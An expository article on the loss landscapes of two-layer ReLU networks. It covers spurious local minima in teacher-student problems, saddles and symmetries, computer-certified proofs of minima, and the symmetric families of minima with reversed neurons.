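# Spurious Local Minima and Low-Loss Paths Between Trained Neural Networks

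## What is a loss landscape, and how could training get stuck in it?

The loss landscape of a neural network is the surface that its training loss forms over all possible settings of its weights, with the loss as height. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. Because the surface is not a single bowl, training can in principle end at a spurious local minimum, a point that is lower than everything around it but higher than the lowest point on the surface. Researchers have proved that small networks have such minima even when a perfect setting of the weights exists. Others have found low-loss paths between large networks trained separately, which seems to suggest a different kind of surface, one whose low regions are connected.

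### Networks, losses and gradient descent

Most of the theory concerns networks with one hidden layer. Such a network receives an input x, a vector of d numbers, and each of its n hidden neurons computes the product wᵢ·x with its own weight vector wᵢ. The neuron outputs that product if it is positive and zero if it is not. This function, max(0, z), goes by the name of rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network's output is a weighted sum over the neurons:

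f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₙ max(0, wₙ·x)

Practical networks also add a constant (a bias) inside each neuron and stack many layers. Many proofs instead simplify the network by fixing every output weight aᵢ at 1, so training adjusts only the vectors wᵢ.

The squared loss on one example is ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the target. The empirical loss is the average of this over a finite dataset, and it is the loss that training on real data lowers. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution of inputs, as though the dataset were infinite. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, note that a badly chosen finite dataset can give even a single neuron many spurious minima, but that this doesn't establish whether the population loss has them too.

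Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss in each weight, and moves every weight a small step against its slope. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from a few random examples at a time, which takes less computation per step but makes the steps noisy. Both methods use only local information, which doesn't show whether there is a lower valley behind the next ridge.

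### Minima and saddles in two dimensions

A single neuron with two weights, a and w, and no ReLU is enough to show what can happen. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is L(a, w) = ½(aw − 1)². *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same toy problem, without the ½, to introduce linear networks.

A point where every slope is zero is a critical point, and gradient descent that lands exactly on one stays there. The loss is zero along the curve aw = 1, which contains (1, 1) and (2, ½). Because the loss is a square, it can't be negative, so these points are global minima. The slopes also vanish at the origin, where the loss is ½. A step from there to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the loss to 0.28, while a step to (0.5, −0.5) raises it to 0.78. The origin is therefore a saddle point, a critical point from which some direction leads down. The Hessian,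 the matrix of second derivatives, has eigenvalues +1 and −1 there, which are the curvatures in the uphill and downhill directions. Every local minimum of this surface is global, even though the surface is not convex. On a convex surface, the straight line between two points never runs below the surface.

With the ReLU restored, the loss is L(a, w) = ½(a max(0, w) − 1)². From (1, 0.5), where the loss is 0.125, one gradient step of size 0.1 leads to (1.025, 0.55) and a loss of 0.095, and further steps bring the loss to zero. Gradient descent started at (1, −1) doesn't move, because the neuron outputs zero whenever w < 0, so the loss is ½ throughout that half-plane and the gradient is zero. Every point there counts as a spurious local minimum, since no nearby point has a lower loss.

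A dead neuron is a simple trap that training can avoid by starting from a different point. Most of the theory concerns minima that are harder to dismiss, because every neuron is active and small changes to the neurons make the loss worse.

### A test with a known answer

When training on real data ends at a loss of 0.3, it is hard to tell why. The network may be too small for the task, or the labels may be noisy, or the search may have got stuck. The teacher-student setting leaves only the last explanation. A fixed network called the teacher, with k neurons and weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ, generates the targets, and a student network with n neurons trains to match them. Safran and Shamir study the population loss

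L(w₁, …, wₙ) = ½ E[(Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x) − Σⱼ max(0, vⱼ·x))²]

where E is the average over inputs x whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. If n is at least k, the student can copy the teacher's vectors and set any spare neurons to zero, and the loss is then exactly zero. Any resting point above zero is a failure of search. Gaussian inputs bring a further convenience, since they allow an exact formula for the gradient in terms of the weight vectors and the angles between them. The price is realism. Real inputs are not Gaussian and no small ReLU network produced their labels, so the setting can establish what is possible more easily than what is typical.

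A student with n = k has matched width, and one with n > k is overparameterized. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) points out that practitioners usually use "overparameterized" to mean having more parameters than data instead.

The smallest interesting case is k = n = 2. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that when the two teacher vectors meet at an angle of at most 90 degrees, every critical point with both student vectors nonzero is a global minimum or a saddle. Training can still look stuck near a saddle. If the teacher vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the initial weights are tiny, the loss begins near 0.66, and both student neurons first turn toward the diagonal between the teacher vectors, which is the best single direction for a small neuron. They then approach a saddle where,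 by the formula of Li and colleagues, the lengths of the two student vectors add up to 1.51. If those lengths are equal, both vectors are near (0.53, 0.53) and the loss is about 0.089. Progress almost stops until a slight difference between the neurons has grown. Then each neuron turns toward a different teacher vector and the loss falls to zero. Anyone who ended the run on the plateau would mistake the saddle for a bad local minimum.

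### Two symmetries

That student has two perfect solutions, because either neuron can match either teacher vector. More generally, reordering the hidden neurons, each with its incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's function, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 20 distinct neurons has 20! orderings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and with several hidden layers the counts for each layer multiply (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*).

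ReLU networks have a second, continuous symmetry. For any positive c, max(0, cz) equals c max(0, z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c does not change the network's output. The curve aw = 1 in the toy problem is a simple example of a family of equivalent weights related by this rescaling. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these and other symmetries, including one in tanh networks, where flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights has no effect. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, while rescaling symmetry fails for many, including tanh. Rescaling symmetry is also absent from the teacher-student problem above, because the output weights are fixed at 1.

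For networks with one hidden layer, these two symmetries are nearly the only ones. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that there is a weight setting arbitrarily close to any other whose only equivalents come from permuting and rescaling neurons. Apart from networks with redundant neurons, the exceptions depend on the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Because of this identity, flipping the sign of all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias changes the output by a linear term. Sometimes several of these terms add up to a constant, which a change in the output bias can offset. In one example from the paper, flipping all three neurons of a small network and changing the output bias from −6 to −10 gives the same function.

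The number of minima is therefore a poor guide to how hard training is. Trillions of global minima may all be copies of one solution, and a spurious minimum has just as many copies, which all share its loss.

### Paths and barriers

Symmetry also creates ridges of higher loss between networks that compute the same function. With the teacher vectors still at (1, 0) and (0, 1), swapping the student's two neurons turns one perfect solution into the other. The networks on the straight line between these solutions compute different functions, so the loss rises from zero to about 0.041 a quarter of the way along and 0.091 halfway, where both neurons equal (½, ½), before falling back to zero.

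A path between two networks is any continuous curve of weight settings from one to the other. Its loss barrier is the greatest height of the loss on the path above the straight-line interpolation of the two endpoint losses, which makes the barrier in this example 0.091. For a straight path between networks of roughly equal loss, Crisostomi gives the usual formula:

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

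Here θ_A and θ_B stand for all the weights of the two networks.

Two points can be joined by a low-loss path even if there is a barrier on the straight line between them. For example, the toy loss ½(aw − 1)² is zero along two curves, one where a and w are both positive and one where both are negative. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) lie on the first curve, which joins them at zero loss, but the loss rises to 0.16 on the straight line between them. No zero-loss path joins (1, 1) to (−1, −1), because every path between them has to cross an axis, where the loss is ½.

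A sublevel set is the set of all weight settings whose loss is at or below a given value, like the flooded part of a map at a given water level. The toy map has two separate lakes at any level below ½, and they meet at ½. Sun and colleagues call a connected piece of a sublevel set a spurious valley if it contains no global minimum. Neither lake is a spurious valley, because each contains a global minimum. The dead half-plane of the ReLU example isn't part of one either, because a path can go from (1, −1) to (1, 0) without raising the loss and then descend. Gradient descent doesn't find this path because the gradient in the half-plane is zero. A landscape can therefore have spurious local minima but no spurious valleys, which is one reason results about traps and results about paths need not contradict each other.

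### From fear of bad minima to hope

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, early critics of neural networks, complained that people spoke "as though becoming trapped on local maxima were rarely a serious problem" (quoted by Sun and colleagues). In 1992 Blum and Rivest showed that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance efficiently. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) partly attributes the field's shrinking to such concerns. The small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s also trained unreliably, and according to *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014), this helped drive researchers to methods with convex losses. Researchers who later trained larger networks, however, noticed that repeated runs ended at about the same performance.

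Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points are a greater obstacle to training than local minima. At a minimum, no eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative. If each eigenvalue were independently as likely to be positive as negative, a critical point in 100 dimensions would be a minimum with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. They relied on a subtler result from statistical physics about random Gaussian functions. In these functions, critical points with higher values have a larger share of negative eigenvalues, so high ones are almost always saddles and nearly all minima have values close to that of the global minimum.

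They checked this on small one-hidden-layer networks with shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). They searched for critical points using Newton's method, which converges to saddles as readily as to minima. The critical points with higher loss did have more downhill directions. This is decent evidence for the trend but weak evidence that bad minima are absent, since the loss of a network is not a random draw and the search found only some of the critical points.

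Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the same picture from the network itself. They wrote the output as a sum over all routes from input to output. Each route contributes an input multiplied by the weights along it, and the ReLUs switch routes on and off. They then simplified this sum until it matched the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physical model of a disordered magnet whose critical points mathematicians had already counted. In a large spin glass, the low-lying minima lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number outside the band shrinks exponentially with size. Experiments on 10 × 10 pixel images of digits were consistent with this picture. In batches of runs with 25 to 500 hidden neurons, the final test losses varied less as the networks grew.

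The simplifications were drastic:

- Every route has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network many routes share one.
- Routes are active at random, with equal probability, whatever the input is.
- Most weights are redundant, and the distinct ones are spread evenly over the network.
- The squares of the weights have a fixed sum.

In *Open Problem*, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and invited others to remove some. Kawaguchi pointed out that these assumptions remove the targets from the simplified loss, so its value doesn't depend on what the network is supposed to learn, and that they also remove the nonlinearity. The spin-glass model also implies that the climb from a typical minimum to the global one grows with the size of the network, which fits poorly with the low-loss paths that experimenters later found between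 trained networks.

Kawaguchi proved more with fewer assumptions. In deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs, every local minimum is global under mild conditions on the data. But with two or more hidden layers, there are saddles whose Hessians have no negative eigenvalues. For example, the loss ½(abc − 1)² has one at the origin, where all second derivatives are zero, although the loss is lower at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Kawaguchi's extension to ReLU networks still assumes that neurons switch on and off independently of the input, which reduces the network to a linear one. Safran and Shamir proved in 2017 that when switching does depend on the input, there can be spurious minima even where a perfect solution exists. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives a three-neuron teacher for which a spurious minimum persists however many neurons the student has.

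## Can training fail when a perfect solution exists?

It can, and Safran and Shamir proved this for the teacher-student problem described above, with Gaussian inputs, output weights fixed at 1, and matched width. The k teacher vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two are perpendicular. This looks like as favourable a problem as a ReLU network could be given, and several groups had hoped to prove that its population loss has no spurious local minima, although Livni and colleagues had reported in 2014 that gradient methods could do badly on it.

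### The loss as a formula

The loss is an average over infinitely many inputs, so the proof first requires a form of it that a computer can evaluate. Expanding the square turns the loss into sums over pairs of neurons:

L = ½ Σᵢⱼ f(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σᵢⱼ f(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ f(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Here f(w, v) = E[max(0, w·x) max(0, v·x)] is the average product of two neurons' outputs. The first sum runs over pairs of student neurons, the second over student-teacher pairs, and the third over pairs of teacher neurons. If ‖w‖ is the length of w and θ is the angle between w and v, then

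f(w, v) = (1/2π) ‖w‖ ‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

The formula goes back to Cho and Saul (2009). *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* contains a short derivation:

1. Multiplying w or v by a positive number multiplies f by the same number. The lengths therefore come out in front, and it is enough to treat vectors of length one.
2. Only the part of x that lies in the plane of w and v affects the two products. This part is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, which looks the same from every direction, so we can take w = (1, 0) and v = (cos θ, sin θ).
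3. In polar coordinates, that part of x is (R cos a, R sin a). The angle a is uniform and independent of R, and R² averages 2. The two products are R cos a and R cos(a − θ). Both are positive when a lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, an arc of length π − θ.
4. The expectation is therefore 1/π times the integral of cos a cos(a − θ) over this arc. Because 2 cos a cos(a − θ) = cos θ + cos(2a − θ), this equals 1/2π times the integral of cos θ + cos(2a − θ). The first term integrates to (π − θ) cos θ and the second to sin θ.

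For two vectors of length one, f is ½ if they point the same way and 1/(2π), about 0.159, if they meet at a right angle. It is zero if they point in opposite directions, since the two neurons are then never active together.

For example, if the teacher vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a student whose two neurons both equal (½, ½) is halfway along the straight line between the two perfect solutions.

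- Both student vectors have length 0.707 and the angle between them is zero, so f is 0.25 for each of the four student pairs. Half their sum is 0.5.
- Each student vector meets each teacher vector at 45 degrees, where f = (1/2π) × 0.707 × (0.707 + 2.356 × 0.707) = 0.267. The four student-teacher pairs add up to 1.068.
- Each teacher vector contributes 0.5 when paired with itself and 0.159 when paired with the other. Half the sum of all four is 0.659.

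The loss is 0.5 − 1.068 + 0.659 = 0.091, which is the barrier height given earlier for that line.

Differentiating f with respect to w gives the gradient, again without any averaging over inputs:

∂f/∂w = (1/2π) (‖v‖ sin θ · w/‖w‖ + (π − θ) v)

At a critical point, these terms have to cancel for every student neuron at once. This gives a system of nk equations in which the unknown weights also appear inside the angles. Safran and Shamir knew of no way to solve it and suspected that its solutions might have no formula, so they used a computer to find candidates.

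### From a candidate to a proof

Gradient descent gets close to a minimum but practically never lands exactly on it. A tiny gradient at the stopping point doesn't prove that there is a minimum nearby, because the surface might keep sloping gently downward for a long way. Safran and Shamir closed this gap with three numbers, computed at the stopping point:

- ε, an upper bound on the length of the gradient;
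- λ, a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which has to be positive;
- B, an upper bound on the size of the third derivative along any direction, valid everywhere within some distance α of the stopping point.

By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance t (at most α) in any direction changes the loss by at least

−εt + ½λt² − (1/6)Bt³

The first term is the steepest possible descent, the second is the guaranteed upward curvature, and the third allows for the curvature to fade along the way. Very close to the stopping point the slope can dominate, and far away the cubic term can. If ε is small enough, there is a range of distances in between where the whole expression is positive. One such distance is

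r = (3λ − √(9λ² − 25Bε)) / 2B

provided that 9λ² is at least 25Bε and r is less than α. (With 24 in place of 25, r would sit exactly on the edge of the range.) Every point at distance r then has a higher loss than the stopping point.

A continuous function has a lowest value on a closed ball. Here the lowest point can't be on the ball's surface, because the centre is lower than every point on the surface. It must therefore be inside the ball, where some small neighbourhood around it contains nothing lower. So it is a local minimum, although nobody has computed its exact coordinates.

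For the smallest case, k = 6, the certified λ is 0.0047. The student neurons range in length from 0.78 to 1.04, which makes Safran and Shamir's general bound on the third derivative about 59. With these values, a gradient shorter than about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ satisfies the condition. Gradient descent ran until the gradient for each neuron was at most 10⁻⁹, so the condition holds by a wide margin. The resulting ball has a radius of 1.12 × 10⁻⁷.

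B depends on how short the neurons can get inside the ball, but the ball's radius r depends on B. To avoid this circularity, the proof fixes a larger ball in advance, with a radius of one thousandth of the longest neuron's length, bounds the third derivative there, and checks that r is smaller than that radius. The loss also has to be smooth inside the ball, so the ball can't contain a point where a neuron is zero or two neurons coincide.

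At k = 6, the loss at the centre of the ball is 0.025. A bound on the Hessian inside the ball limits how quickly the slope can grow, and it implies that the loss falls by less than 10⁻¹² between the centre and any other point of the ball. The minimum in the ball therefore has a loss of about 0.025, and it is spurious because a perfect solution has zero loss.

Rounding errors were the remaining problem. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds after every operation. Such errors were unlikely to turn an eigenvalue of 0.0047 negative, but a proof requires a guaranteed limit on them. Safran and Shamir therefore used a software package that guarantees as many digits as the user requests. This was straightforward for the loss, the gradient and B, which all have explicit formulas.

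The smallest eigenvalue was harder because it is usually computed by a long iterative procedure. They computed approximate eigenvalues and eigenvectors with ordinary arithmetic, then used the exact package to bound three errors: the rounding of the Hessian's entries, the difference between the Hessian and its approximate decomposition, and the deviation of the computed eigenvectors from being exactly perpendicular. Weyl's inequality, a standard result about symmetric matrices, guarantees that the true smallest eigenvalue is at least the computed one minus these errors. Checking one candidate took anywhere from under a minute to a few hours.

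### What the theorem covers

The theorem states that for k orthonormal teacher vectors in k dimensions, the population loss has spurious local minima when the student has k neurons (n = k) and k is any integer from 6 to 20. The same is true when the student has one extra neuron (n = k + 1) and k is 8 or any integer from 10 to 19.

The upper limit of 20 is only where the checking stopped. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network*, treated k as a variable and wrote whole families of critical points as power series in 1/√k. One family contains the minimum found at k = 6. In companion work, they proved that the critical points in these families are spurious minima for all k from 6 or 7 upward, depending on the family.

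The input dimension doesn't have to equal k either. If the inputs get extra coordinates that the teacher ignores, and the student's vectors get zeros in those positions, the gradient's length doesn't change. Each extra coordinate adds the same n eigenvalues to the Hessian, so checking one extra coordinate is enough for any number of them. Safran and Shamir ran this check, which shows that these minima remain local minima when the input has extra dimensions.

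Extra dimensions don't create new minima of this kind either. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* proves that at any local minimum where the student's output weights are nonnegative, every neuron that contributes to the output has a weight vector in the span of the teacher's vectors. With an orthonormal teacher, the search for such minima can therefore stay in k dimensions.

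The result extends to random teachers because random Gaussian vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, two random directions are typically within about two degrees of perpendicular. After a rotation and a rescaling, a random teacher is therefore close to an orthonormal one. The proof above established a definite gap between the loss at the centre of the ball and the loss on its surface. A small enough change to the teacher can't close this gap, so the ball still contains a spurious minimum. For teacher vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the probability that this fails shrinks exponentially with the input dimension d.

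Spurious minima are "common", as the paper's title puts it, in the sense that nearly all teachers of these sizes have them if the input dimension is high enough. The argument doesn't apply to low-dimensional random teachers, whose vectors can meet at any angle.

### How often gradient descent ends in one

A spurious minimum could exist and still be practically impossible to hit. To find out, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each network size, with a step size of 0.1 and random initial vectors of typical length one. They counted a run as successful if the final loss was below 0.001. The exact cutoff hardly matters, since no run ended between 0.001 and 0.01. They then applied the certificate to the failures, checking only one representative of each group of candidates that differed by a reordering of neurons or coordinates. Nearly all of the failures passed. These are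 some of the results at matched width:

| Neurons (n = k) | Runs ending in a verified spurious minimum | Average loss there | Average smallest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 | 0.0047 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 73.6% | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| 17 | 89.7% | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 94% | 0.033 | 0.038 |

At k = 6 the failure matters little in practice, because anyone whose run gets stuck in a spurious minimum can start again. At k = 20 only about one run in twenty succeeds, so a 95% chance of at least one success requires nearly 60 runs. The smallest curvature also grows about eightfold between k = 6 and k = 20, so the minima found in larger networks are, on average, further from being saddles.

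These rates depend on how much of the starting region leads to each kind of minimum, so counting the minima would not have predicted them. At k = 6, reordering the neurons gives 720 copies of the perfect solution. The spurious minimum found there has 4,320 copies by Arjevani and Field's count, because relabelling the input coordinates produces further ones. Although there are six times as many spurious minima as perfect solutions, only three runs in a thousand ended at a spurious minimum.

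The loss at the spurious minima is also fairly low. The teacher's output has a variance of about 0.34k, so a model that always predicted the average output would have a loss of 1.02 at k = 6 and 3.41 at k = 20. The average loss in the spurious minima is about 2.4% of this at k = 6 and 1% at k = 20. A student stuck in one at k = 20 therefore still reproduces about 99% of the variation in the teacher's output on average, which would be good enough for many applications.

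Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 10,000 starts at n = k = 17. About 13% of their runs reached the global minimum, compared with about 10% in the original. They also tested whether fixing the output weights caused the failures. The success rate was 13.24% when they trained the output weights too and 13.25% when they kept them fixed. The noise in SGD doesn't obviously help either. They showed that SGD with a fresh example at each step follows the same path as noiseless gradient descent if the step size shrinks toward zero as the input dimension grows, but this result doesn't cover larger steps.

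### Smaller networks

With fewer than six neurons, every one of Safran and Shamir's runs seemed to reach a global minimum, so they had no candidate spurious minima to certify. This is limited evidence that these smaller networks have no spurious minima, because a thousand successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, the rate they measured at k = 6.

Proofs exist for the smallest cases. For a single neuron, Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, proved a lower bound of just under one half on the probability that gradient descent from a small random start finds the teacher. For two neurons, he identified regions of the plane spanned by the teacher vectors that contain no critical points, but left the rest of the surface unresolved.

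*No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network* (Wu, Luo and Lee, 2018) proved that every local minimum is global when the network has two hidden units. This result, combined with earlier ones on how gradient descent avoids saddles, implies that training converges to a perfect solution. The theorem of Li, Wu and colleagues described above is a newer result on two neurons.

Even with two neurons, whether spurious minima exist depends on the signs of the teacher's output weights, which are all positive in the results so far. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, studied a two-neuron student whose output weights always take their best values for the current hidden weights. The loss then depends on only two angles, so they could map the whole surface. When the teacher's output weights had the same sign,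 they found no spurious minima. When the signs were opposite, spurious minima appeared in which both student neurons line up with the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched. Fewer runs ended in these minima as the angle between the two teacher vectors grew.

The threshold of six neurons also depends on the teacher vectors being orthogonal. The three-neuron teacher mentioned earlier, from *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, has vectors of length one in the plane, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. With this teacher, a three-neuron student already has a spurious minimum, even when its output weights can change. The proof builds on the 2018 certificate. It starts from a candidate with rational coordinates and shows that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above a fixed positive number, throughout a small box around the candidate.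 Because the gradient at the centre is also small enough, the box contains exactly one local minimum. The result has been verified in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step.

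## What do the spurious minima look like, and why are they stable?

In the smallest spurious minimum that Safran and Shamir certified, at n = k = 6, five student neurons have nearly found their teacher vectors and the sixth points the wrong way. If the teacher vectors lie along the six coordinate axes, the first two student vectors are

w₁ = (−0.6015, 0.2245, 0.2245, 0.2245, 0.2245, 0.2245)

w₂ = (0.3080, 0.9867, −0.0504, −0.0504, −0.0504, −0.0504)

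The other four look like w₂, except that the 0.9867 is in the third, fourth, fifth or sixth position. The vector w₁ makes an angle of about 140 degrees with its teacher vector v₁, so it is a reversed neuron. In a perfect solution it would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The five aligned neurons are each about 18 degrees from their teacher vectors, mostly because each has a component of 0.3080 along v₁.

### Why a reversed neuron fits almost as well

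The explanation starts from the identity max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. Reversing a neuron's weight vector changes the sign of z, which flips the first term and leaves the second alone. Summed over neurons, the first terms make up a linear function of the input, and the second terms make up an even function, one that takes the same value at x and −x. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* uses this identity to split the loss exactly:

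L = ½ E[(½ Σᵢ |wᵢ·x| − ½ Σⱼ |vⱼ·x|)²] + ⅛ ‖Σᵢ wᵢ − Σⱼ vⱼ‖²

The cross term vanishes because an even function times a linear one averages to zero when the inputs x and −x are equally likely. Reversing the direction of a neuron's vector doesn't change the even part, and the linear part depends only on the sum of the student's vectors.

Suppose w₁ equals −v₁ exactly and the other neurons match their teacher vectors. The even part is then zero, but the sum of the student's vectors is off by 2v₁, so the linear part is ⅛ × 4 = 0.5. The aligned neurons can reduce this error by tilting toward v₁. In the certified minimum, their components along v₁ add up to 1.54 and the reversed neuron's is −0.60, so the first coordinate of the sum is 0.9385. The other five are each 1.0096, and the target for all six is 1. Calculated from these published weights, the linear part is ⅛ × (0.0615² + 5 × 0.0096²), or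 about 0.0005. The total loss is 0.025, so about 98% of it comes from the even part.

The remaining loss comes from this leaning. If an aligned neuron leans toward v₁ by a small amount ε, its even term changes by about ½ε(v₁·x), with a sign that depends on which side of zero vᵢ·x falls. These signs are independent across neurons, so the errors partly cancel, and their mean squares add up to a loss of about (k − 1)ε²/8. The leans must total about 2, or ε = 2/(k − 1) per neuron, which gives a loss of 1/(2(k − 1)). When k is large, this is far less than the 0.5 that the leaning removes.

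Tilting the reversed neuron toward the other teacher vectors can lower the loss further. The best tilt is about 4/(πk), which multiplies the loss by 1 − 4/π², or 0.59. This accounts for the 0.2245 entries in w₁. The small negative entries in w₂ cancel the tilt's effect on the sum.

### Why it doesn't turn back

The certificate guarantees that no small change to the weights improves on this minimum, and the split shows why. If the reversed neuron turned toward v₁ on its own, the sum would soon overshoot, because the other neurons are still leaning. If they all moved together, the sum could stay correct, but the even part would get worse. To change sides, w₁ has to shrink to zero or become perpendicular to v₁, and either way it then contributes nothing that resembles |v₁·x|.

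For example, along the straight line from this minimum to the perfect solution with w₁ = v₁, the linear part falls steadily from 0.0005 to zero. But halfway, where w₁ has a length of only 0.32, the loss formula gives 0.084, more than three times the loss at the spurious minimum.

Huang and colleagues call this a compensation mechanism. The aligned neurons offset the reversed neuron's error until the gradient vanishes, so gradient descent no longer turns the reversed neuron. When Huang and colleagues moved networks slightly away from such a minimum and resumed gradient descent, the networks returned to it.

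They also tried other activation functions, and the results fit the even-linear account. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, still has a large even part, and their 12-neuron networks again had reversed neurons. The error function, an S-shaped curve, has no even part, so a reversed neuron outputs the negative of an aligned one. No reversed neurons appeared at the local minima in their runs with this function. This small test used only a few starting points and held the length of each neuron fixed.

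Holding the lengths fixed in ReLU networks made little difference either. At n = k = 17, 14.12% of those runs reached a global minimum, compared with 13.25% for ordinary gradient descent, so the compensation must come mainly from the leaning. When Huang and colleagues also forced the student vectors to stay perpendicular to each other, training failed completely and most final losses were near 0.22. They argue that this constraint rules out compensation, but that is hard to reconcile with the six-neuron minimum, where every pair of student vectors is already within one degree of perpendicular. It seems more plausible that, as they also suggest, neurons need to overlap for a while on the way to a good solution, which the constraint forbids.

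### From one minimum to whole families

The 36 weights of the six-neuron minimum take only five different values. Arjevani and Field noticed that this kind of regularity is typical and proposed a general principle in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (2019).

We can reorder both the student's neurons and the input coordinates without changing the loss, because the teacher vectors lie along the axes and the teacher's output is a sum. If we write the student's vectors as the rows of a matrix, the perfect solution is the identity matrix, which stays the same when we apply one reordering to both rows and columns. There are 6! = 720 such reorderings. The spurious minimum stays the same only under the 5! = 120 that leave the reversed neuron in place, so it keeps much, but not all, of the teacher's symmetry. Rows and columns can be reordered separately in 720 ×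 720 ways, and each copy of the minimum arises from 120 of them, which gives the 4,320 copies mentioned earlier.

The principle is that spurious minima generally keep large parts of the teacher's symmetry in this way. Arjevani and Field have not proved that every spurious minimum obeys it, but their experiments supported it for other input distributions, for smooth activation functions and for networks with a few layers. When they made the teacher less symmetric, the symmetry of the minima changed accordingly.

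Symmetry makes the equations for a critical point manageable. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the method for k-dimensional inputs:

1. Consider only matrices with the symmetry of the minimum. With one reversed neuron, five numbers describe such a matrix, however large k is.
2. The gradient at a symmetric matrix has the same symmetry. The k² equations for a critical point therefore reduce to five.
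3. In these five equations k is just a coefficient, so it can take fractional values too.
4. As k goes to infinity, the solution becomes very simple: the aligned neurons match their teacher vectors and the reversed neuron is exactly reversed.
5. From this limit, a standard theorem on implicit functions gives a unique curve of solutions for finite k, which can be written as a power series in 1/√k.

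For one reversed neuron, the leading terms are a lean of 2/k for each aligned neuron, a lean of 4/(πk) for the reversed one, and a loss of

(½ − 2/π²)/k ≈ 0.297/k

The argument about leaning gives this same loss for large k. The leading term doubles with two reversed neurons and triples with three.

These terms are only rough approximations at small k. For k = 6, they give leans of 0.33 and 0.21, close to the true values of 0.31 and 0.22, but they overestimate the loss at 0.050, twice its true value.

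Arjevani and Field followed the curve down through fractional values of k and found that the critical point with one reversed neuron changes from a minimum into a saddle at k ≈ 5.71. This fits the experiments, in which the first spurious minima appeared at six neurons, with a smallest Hessian eigenvalue of just 0.0047. The critical point also exists in smaller networks, but in those networks gradient descent can leave it.

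### Minima that training never finds

Other families have almost every neuron reversed. In the most symmetric of them, all k neurons are, and to leading order

wᵢ = −vᵢ + (2/k)(v₁ + … + vₖ)

These vectors add up to exactly the teacher's sum, so the linear part of the loss vanishes. The even part approaches ½ − 1/π, about 0.18, as k grows, whereas the loss with only a few reversed neurons falls toward zero. At k = 100, this loss is still only about 1% of the loss of a model that always predicts the average output.

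These high-loss points are true local minima, yet gradient descent from ordinary random starting weights has never been seen to end at one. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, rule out a low starting loss as the explanation, because the expected loss at a random start grows in proportion to k and is far above 0.18.

Curvature doesn't offer an obvious explanation either. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, computed the Hessian eigenvalues at the global minima and at several families of spurious ones. At a global minimum with k = 20, the 400 eigenvalues are approximately:

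| Eigenvalue | Formula | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.091 | ¼ − 1/(2π) | 190 |
| 0.25 | ¼ | 19 |
| 0.41 | ¼ + 1/(2π) | 170 |
| 2.8 | k/(2π) − 0.35 | 1 |
| 5.25 | (k + 1)/4 | 19 |
| 5.8 | k/4 + 0.85 | 1 |

Most directions are gently curved, but about k are much steeper and get steeper as the network grows. Researchers had long observed such lopsided spectra in trained networks, but Arjevani and Field were the first to prove that they occur in a ReLU network of any finite size. At the spurious minima they studied, the eigenvalues are the same except for differences that shrink at least as fast as 1/√k.

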